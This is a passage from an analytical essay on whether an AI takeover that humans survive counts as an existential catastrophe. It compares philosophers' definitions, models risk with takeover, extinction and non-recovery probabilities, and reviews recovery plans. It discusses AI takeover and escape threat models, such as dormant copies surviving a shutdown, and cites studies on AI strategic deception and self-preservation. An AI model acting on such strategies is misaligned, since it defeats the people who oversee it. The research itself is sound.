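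On another reading, humanity's potential is how well the future would go if humanity acted as well as possible. This excludes many of the cases that worry people, because a lasting dictatorship is a disaster precisely when we don't expect humanity to act well. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value.

Greaves nevertheless prefers a definition that includes permanence, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She explains why with a deliberately unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. This could be as bad as extinction, but Greaves thinks it may be useful to exclude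 such cases and concentrate on realistic ones, in which the damage extends across the whole future.

Requiring permanence brings back the difficulty about a takeover that ends after ten thousand years only if the loss must actually last for ever. But Greaves describes the realistic cases as ones where *expected* welfare is lower across the whole of humanity's possible future. When the takeover with a 10% chance of recovery happens, it lowers expected welfare for every later century, however distant, because there is at least a 90% chance that people won't have recovered by then. So the takeover counts, even if people do eventually recover. If recovery were slow but certain, expected welfare would return to normal in the distant centuries, and the takeover wouldn't count.

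The table applies these definitions to three outcomes. It assumes that life under AI rule has little value and that, if humans go extinct, no worthwhile successors replace them.

| What the event must cause | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Disempowerment for 10,000 years, then full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature extinction | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Loss of most of the future's actual value | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count if the future after recovery is long |
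| Loss of most of its expected value | Counts | Counts if recovery was unlikely or impossible from the start | Counts if recovery was unlikely at the start |
| Permanent loss of most of its expected value | Counts | As in the row above | As in the row above, if "permanent" refers to expected welfare |
| Loss of the best future still possible | Strictly, doesn't count | Doesn't count if any escape was possible | Doesn't count |

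### A delay of several million years

If people were certain to recover after ten thousand years, the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions, as long as the future after recovery was long and good. This fits with Bostrom's 2013 remark that a delay of "even several million years" is brief. He was writing about a delay before a technologically mature civilization begins to use its resources well. Such a civilization would start with one planet and perhaps some of the nearby solar system, and since nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. Most of its value would therefore come very late, so a slow start would lose little of it.

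In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. A temporary disempowerment cuts a notch in the curve, and the area of the notch is the value lost.

Bostrom's cautious figures for Parfit's wars were a billion people for a billion years. On those figures, ten thousand years of worthless AI rule would remove one part in 100,000 of the future's total value, and five million years would remove half of one per cent. A 1% chance of immediate extinction would reduce expected value by as much as ten million years of such rule. So anyone who cares only about total value should prefer nine million years of worthless AI rule, with certain recovery afterwards, to a 1% chance of extinction. If humanity could settle other star systems, the share lost to temporary AI rule would be smaller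 still.

Temporary disempowerment would avoid being an existential catastrophe only if people later recovered nearly everything. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so AI systems that spread at even a tenth of the speed of light could settle all of it within a couple of million years. People who regained control of the Earth after that might find the other stars occupied, or their energy already spent. Bostrom's remark is about time lost before a good future begins, so it doesn't show that a takeover would do little harm if the AI systems used up the resources for that future in the meantime.

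### The people who live through it

If a billion people were alive at any one time and each lived for a hundred years, ten thousand years of AI rule would cover a hundred billion lives, roughly the number of people who have ever been born. It is hard to accept that the misery of that many people would be a small loss just because far more people might live well afterwards.

In 2013 Bostrom classified risks by how many generations they affect and how severely. A tyranny that ruined the lives of several hundred generations would be "trans-generational" and "crushing", but not existential, because existential risks must affect all or almost all future generations. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this kind of ranking puts mass suffering across the planet into a less serious category. Bostrom doesn't deny that such suffering is terrible, but his rule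 of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule gives no weight to a temporary tyranny unless the tyranny makes a permanent loss more likely. Bostrom also says that the rule is not absolute and that there are other moral aims.

The loss from a temporary tyranny is small in this calculation partly because life under AI rule is treated as worth nothing, when it might be much worse. Even so, on Bostrom's cautious numbers, the tyranny would be as bad as extinction only if each of the hundred billion lives under it were about 100,000 times as bad as an ordinary life is good. Someone who gives very strong priority to preventing suffering would reject this way of weighing suffering against happiness, because they think no number of happy people in the distant future can make up for the torment of those who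 came before.

Others hold the "person-affecting" view that what matters is how things go for particular people, and that failing to create happy people harms nobody. For those alive at the takeover, it makes little difference whether AI rule lasts two hundred years or for ever, because they will die under it either way, though they might care what happens to their descendants. It's harder to say whether a takeover would harm people born later. It would change who met whom, so most of them would never have existed without it, and it isn't obvious how it could have made them worse off unless their lives were so bad that they weren't worth living.

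Greaves notes that it's unclear what person-affecting views imply about extinction, and that some people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad would probably still count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. For simplicity, she defines an existential catastrophe as one "about as bad as extinction", but these people would need a different standard, and she leaves open what it should be.

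Bostrom replies to the person-affecting view that even someone who cares only about particular individuals should consider the long run, because minds running on computers could live indefinitely, and so could people with good enough medicine. But this reply applies only to people who survive until the good future arrives. Most people under a hostile AI regime would presumably die of old age first, unless their rulers gave them the necessary medicine.

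Bostrom himself reaches very different conclusions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Ageing will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best strategy involves moving quickly. By this standard, several decades is a long delay. In the online version of the paper, he adds that he set aside the impersonal perspective and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall.

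We also have reasons to care about the interruption itself. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our concern for the future on commitment to a shared human project. This project includes the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge and the continuation of particular cultural traditions. Adams thinks continuity matters to it as it does to a person's own plans. People who regained control after ten thousand years might build an excellent civilization but be unable to resume most of what their ancestors had been doing, a loss we would overlook if we only added up the value of each century.

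*Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, warns that abstract definitions often mask moral assumptions. The phrase "a large fraction of expected value" could easily mask them, because people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which takeovers qualify. In one possible future, humans live comfortably on Earth for ever, under AI systems that waste the rest of the galaxy. In another, humans live in misery for ten thousand years and then recover everything. Someone who adds up all the value there could ever be will think the comfortable future far worse, while someone who cares most about the people living through the disempowerment will think the opposite, even though it is permanent only in the comfortable future.

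## What changes in the case for AI risk when the two outcomes are separated?

A short version of the case for AI risk is that AI systems might take over and that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. If people survive the takeover, the second claim depends on the unstated premise that they would never regain their influence.

To see how much that premise matters, let T be the chance of an AI takeover, x the chance that a takeover kills everyone, and q the chance that any survivors never recover. (In the expected-value formula, q stood for the opposite, the chance that they do.) The probability of an existential catastrophe through takeover is then

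T × [x + (1 − x) × q].

The x inside the brackets covers worlds where everyone dies in the takeover or soon after. The rest covers worlds with survivors, but counts only those where people never recover. If the survivors lived under AI rule for 5,000 years and then died out, that world would count towards q. The formula also assumes that the AI systems would do little of value with the future, whether or not any people were still alive.

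Suppose T is 10% and x is 20%. If q is 90%, the total is 10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 9.2%. If q is 30%, it is 4.4%. So two people can agree on how likely a takeover is and how likely it is to kill everyone, and still disagree about existential risk by a factor of about two. If x is 100%, nobody survives a takeover, so q doesn't matter and the total is T.

These numbers are only illustrations. The table keeps T at 10% and varies the other two.

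| Chance that a takeover kills everyone (x) | Total if survivors always recover (q = 0) | Total if q = 30% | Total if q = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The total always lies between T × x, the chance of extinction through takeover, and T itself. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, reached a similar range by basing estimates on sets of events that might resemble an AI takeover or an AI-caused extinction. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction, and existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, but if the gap is really that wide, most of the uncertainty about existential risk is uncertainty about q.

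The value of q should be an average over only the takeovers that people survive, but it's easy to average over all takeovers by mistake. Suppose half of possible takeovers are by an overwhelmingly strong AI, which kills everyone 40% of the time and otherwise keeps the survivors powerless for good 95% of the time. The other half are by a much weaker AI, which never kills everyone and keeps people powerless for good only 5% of the time. The average x is 20%, and a simple average of the two q values is 50%, which gives a total of 6%. But people survive fewer of the takeovers by the strong AI, so the correct q is about 39% and the total is 5.1%.

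### Adding a loss of influence without a takeover

The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment. To include it, let G be the chance that humanity loses its influence in this way, and g the chance that it never gets it back. The total becomes

T × [x + (1 − x) × q] + G × g.

If G is 10% and g is 50%, the extra term adds 5 percentage points, which is more than the whole takeover branch contributes when q is 30%. A gradual loss that ends with AI systems seizing power should go under T, to avoid counting the same world twice.

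There is no reason for g to equal q. After a gradual loss, many AI systems might still follow instructions and people might still have elections, which should help them recover. But people might also be comfortable and see no reason to try. Extinction through AI without any takeover, for instance if terrorists used an AI system to design a pandemic, would need a further term.

### Which objections apply to which outcome?

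Many critics doubt that AI could kill everyone. If they are right, x is low. But a lower x means people are more likely to survive, so unless something else changes, disempowerment becomes more likely. With q at 90%, reducing x from 20% to zero lowers the total only from 9.2% to 9.0%. With q at 30%, the same reduction lowers it from 4.4% to 3.0%.

Other critics doubt that AI systems could stay in control forever. These doubts lower q but don't change x, so the 2% chance of extinction would remain even if survivors were certain to recover. Someone who thinks a takeover would kill everyone can accept every argument about recovery and be no less worried.

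An argument that AI won't become capable enough to take over, or that people would stop it, lowers T and so reduces both risks. The objection that life under AI rule might be pleasant is a reason to doubt that permanent disempowerment would destroy most of the future's value, but it doesn't change T, x or q, and it doesn't reduce the concern about extinction.

An objection often affects more than one of the numbers, depending on why the critic expects people to survive. If the AI is too weak to kill everyone, x and q are probably both low. If it spares people out of slight concern for them, x is low but q might still be high.

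In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people, but that extinction is unlikely. He also thinks that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% should make little difference to most people's decisions.

For total existential risk, this advice is right if q is high. With T at 10% and q at 90%, moving x from 10% to 90% raises the total from 9.1% to 9.9%. With q at 30%, the same change raises it from 3.7% to 9.3%. So the advice best suits people who already think a takeover would almost always be permanent.

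John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, because they would fight back. If he is right, the survivors of a takeover would usually number in the billions and still have their cities and skills, which should make recovery more likely than it would be for a few scattered bands. Recovery would still depend on how completely the AI had disarmed them.

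### Does the argument for extinction carry over to disempowerment?

In the online essay *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov complains that people use the word "doom" for both extinction and disempowerment, and are vague about when to judge the outcome. Nesov distinguishes three levels: extinction, disempowerment, and "eutopia", a future that is good for humanity. Disempowerment causes confusion because some people assume it leads to extinction, while others think it would be fine. Many people already feel powerless but reasonably content.

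Nesov thinks many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction still work if some AI systems care about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form, at least for a while. They would then be arguments that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable in the most likely scenario. So if disempowerment is a similarly serious problem, an objection that applies only to extinction will "tend to miss the point".

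Much of this seems right. If a critic persuaded Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would leave a few million people alive on a reservation, that would give him no reason to think that people could have stopped the AI from taking over, or that it would ask them what to do with the solar system. His claims about strange goals and superior ability are as relevant to whether people lose control as to whether they die.

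But these arguments concern the takeover itself, and they mostly raise T. The result is as serious as extinction, in Bostrom's sense, only if the survivors also never recover, and Nesov gives no argument that they wouldn't. If T stays at 10% and x falls from 90% to 10% because AI systems turn out to care slightly, the total stays above 9% only if q is at least 89%.

Yudkowsky's claims about the AI's superior ability could help fill the gap, but Nesov changes the AI's goals by supposing that it cares a little about humanity. Such an AI might want to keep people as they are, like animals in a nature reserve, or it might be willing to let them grow. We can't infer which from the argument for extinction, because in that argument the AI doesn't care about people at all.

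The gap also shows in Nesov's definition of a good future, or eutopia. In it, people who want to can become far more capable beings, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". AI systems that let some humans grow more powerful but kept them in ornamental roles would impose such a ceiling. By this standard, people who are powerless for a few centuries but free to catch up with the AI systems eventually could be on their way to eutopia. Disempowerment is then bad because of the ceiling, and anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why the ceiling would never be lifted.

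Nesov accepts that some people would not find disempowerment undesirable, and that it might be unavoidable even in a good future. He therefore sees some sense in a movement that campaigns only against extinction. This is sensible, but such a campaign's arguments can't also show that survivors would permanently lose their influence.

### When does humanity count as having survived?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then consider how either step could fail. Scientific barriers might stop progress, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable any that do have one.

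Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. With a 10% chance each, the result is about 66%, and with a 90% chance each, it is 0.01%.

What "destroyed" means here is not quite what this topic needs. They separate four outcomes:

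- extinction
- near-extinction, in which the population is drastically reduced over thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives

The first three count as not surviving. Loss of control by itself counts as surviving. People who live freely under an AI government therefore have a survival story, even if they are, in Bales's terms, disenfranchised and never again have a say in where civilization goes.

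Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems seize the Earth and leave people to flourish, within limits, in a kind of wildlife refuge. They count it among the stories in which humanity survives because of the AI's goals. But they say in a footnote that on some definitions it wouldn't fully count as survival, because the AI might severely restrict people's autonomy.

They also look a few thousand years ahead, which is long enough for near-extinction or a loss of autonomy to count as destruction, though people might recover from either later. So their total includes some catastrophes that could be temporary and leaves out some that would be permanent.

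They say that their choice of terms doesn't affect their arguments and that readers can substitute their own, though a stricter notion of doom would have a lower probability and a broader one a higher probability, and the difference could be large. They point out that humanity would survive if AI systems were merely indifferent to us and had no reason to destroy us. That wouldn't be enough to keep people in charge, because an indifferent AI could still end up running almost everything.

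Suppose each safeguard has a 50% chance of working. Both barriers to powerful AI then fail in 25% of worlds, and in half of those, 12.5% of the total, the AI's goals let humanity survive. Suppose also that in half of these surviving worlds, 6.25% of the total, people live pleasantly but AI systems govern. If humanity never regained control in any of those AI-governed worlds, the chance of destruction or permanent disempowerment would be 12.5%, twice the original 6.25%. If it never regained control in 30% of them, the chance would be about 8%.

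Cappelen and colleagues also argue that people could hardly keep dangerous AI systems under control for thousands of years. Every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over time. The same reasoning applies to AI systems keeping people out of power, but perhaps less strongly. Human operators get tired and make mistakes that an AI wouldn't. AI systems in power could also recover from a guard's failure or the loss of a city, whereas people couldn't recover from failing to stop an AI from killing everyone.

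### Must "loss of control" be irreversible?

Some definitions of loss of control don't specify whether anyone could regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that lost this ability for a few hours would meet that condition. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

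The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaces this with the condition that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Neither version requires the loss to be permanent.

Stix and colleagues quote two more definitions. The research organisation RAND refers to human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with consequences that may be catastrophic. A statement that experts signed in Shanghai in 2025 refers to systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. Both definitions cover how severe the harm could be, but neither mentions recovery.

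A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date". It technically covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions and an AI takeover that lasts a million years.

Academic definitions vary just as much. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most writers never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is then a matter of degree, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. People can also lose control without AI systems gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient, and systems far below superintelligence could cause that. The definition doesn't require the loss to be irreversible, and they say such losses have been possible for a long time.

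Their definition does help to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to get what we want from the world, which people often confuse. Only the second is disempowerment. They say that to have control, people need the ability to set and change goals; a working way to observe, decide and act; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and subordinate parts whose goals are sufficiently in line with the whole. Someone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent could say which of these humanity would never get back, and why.

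Researchers have mostly collected evidence about losing control in the first place. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. Three of the reviewers independently rated how well each study measured the property, how fully it covered it, and whether the results would carry over to real use.

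The review rates loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the most evidence of any property, with seven study assessments, but even there it's unclear whether the systems were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in an artificial test. The two studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer ones.

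Uuk and colleagues concentrate on power-seeking AI because they think a system that resists correction would have the most severe and irreversible consequences. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the eight properties how long people would stay powerless. The review also leaves out losses of control that come from people delegating decisions, so it doesn't help with G or g either.

A policymaker can't use an estimate of the probability that people lose control as the probability of an existential catastrophe, or even of a takeover. Separate estimates of how likely people are to lose control, to die, and to regain control if they live would be more useful. They would make it easy to distinguish someone who thinks people are likely to lose control and unlikely to regain it if they live from someone who expects extinction.

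### Protecting the means of recovery

If q matters, people can reduce existential risk by making recovery more likely, as well as by preventing takeovers. Gruetzemacher has one of the more detailed plans for recovery. He wants regaining control to be possible, even if extremely costly, in situations where it would otherwise be impossible. His examples include energy infrastructure with physical shutdown mechanisms that only people can operate, and cryptographic locks in the hardware of autonomous machines. The idea is that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if it faces physical and mathematical limits it can't get around.

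He also wants people to be able to survive the measures they take against an AI. In the worst cases, stopping it would mean cutting off the power supply and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Governments would be more willing to do this if they had already secured supplies of food and medicine. An AI planning a takeover might also be deterred if it knew that people could survive without power.

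A hostile AI could survive a shutdown by leaving dormant copies on ordinary devices and starting up again when the power returned. People would have to remove it before restoring normal service, or the recovery might not last.

Sienicki and Sienicki think people may need to set up fallback systems long before anything looks like a crisis, especially if they are losing influence gradually. They warn that backups may fail along with the systems they are meant to replace if both depend on the same infrastructure.

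These measures would lower q mainly by giving people a good chance to regain control in the first days or years. A shutdown switch is useful as long as people can reach it, but an AI that controlled the factories could build power stations without one, and it could threaten or persuade the people who held the keys. The measures would do much less for people who had been powerless for a century, except where knowledge or equipment survived out of the AI's reach.

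### Is it pointless to plan for recovery?

Someone who thinks that a takeover means extinction will see stockpiles and backups as a distraction, since no one would be left to use them. Under the formula, reducing q lowers the total by T × (1 − x) times the reduction, so it matters less as x rises. With T at 10% and x at 20%, lowering q from 90% to 80% reduces existential risk by 0.8 percentage points. If x is 95%, the same change in q reduces it by only 0.05 points, while lowering T from 10% to 9% would reduce it by about one point. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die, should therefore want the money and attention to go to preventing superintelligence.

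Gruetzemacher partly agrees. He writes that situations in which regaining control is impossible "implicitly require no plan" for response and recovery. He proposes preparing early enough that regaining control is impossible in fewer situations, which can be worth doing even for someone who is sure that a completed takeover would kill everyone. T falls if people can shut down the power grid before an AI has finished taking over, or if the prospect of a shutdown deters it from trying. A food reserve that makes a shutdown bearable also lowers T, but preparations that are useful only to survivors, such as hidden libraries, do not.

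The chance that an AI takeover would kill everyone matters a lot when deciding whether to prepare for life afterwards. If that chance is 10%, a given improvement in survivors' chances of recovery is worth nine times as much as if it is 90%, because survivors are nine times as likely. Preparation is worth little if survivors would recover anyway, or if nothing people do now could affect whether they recover.
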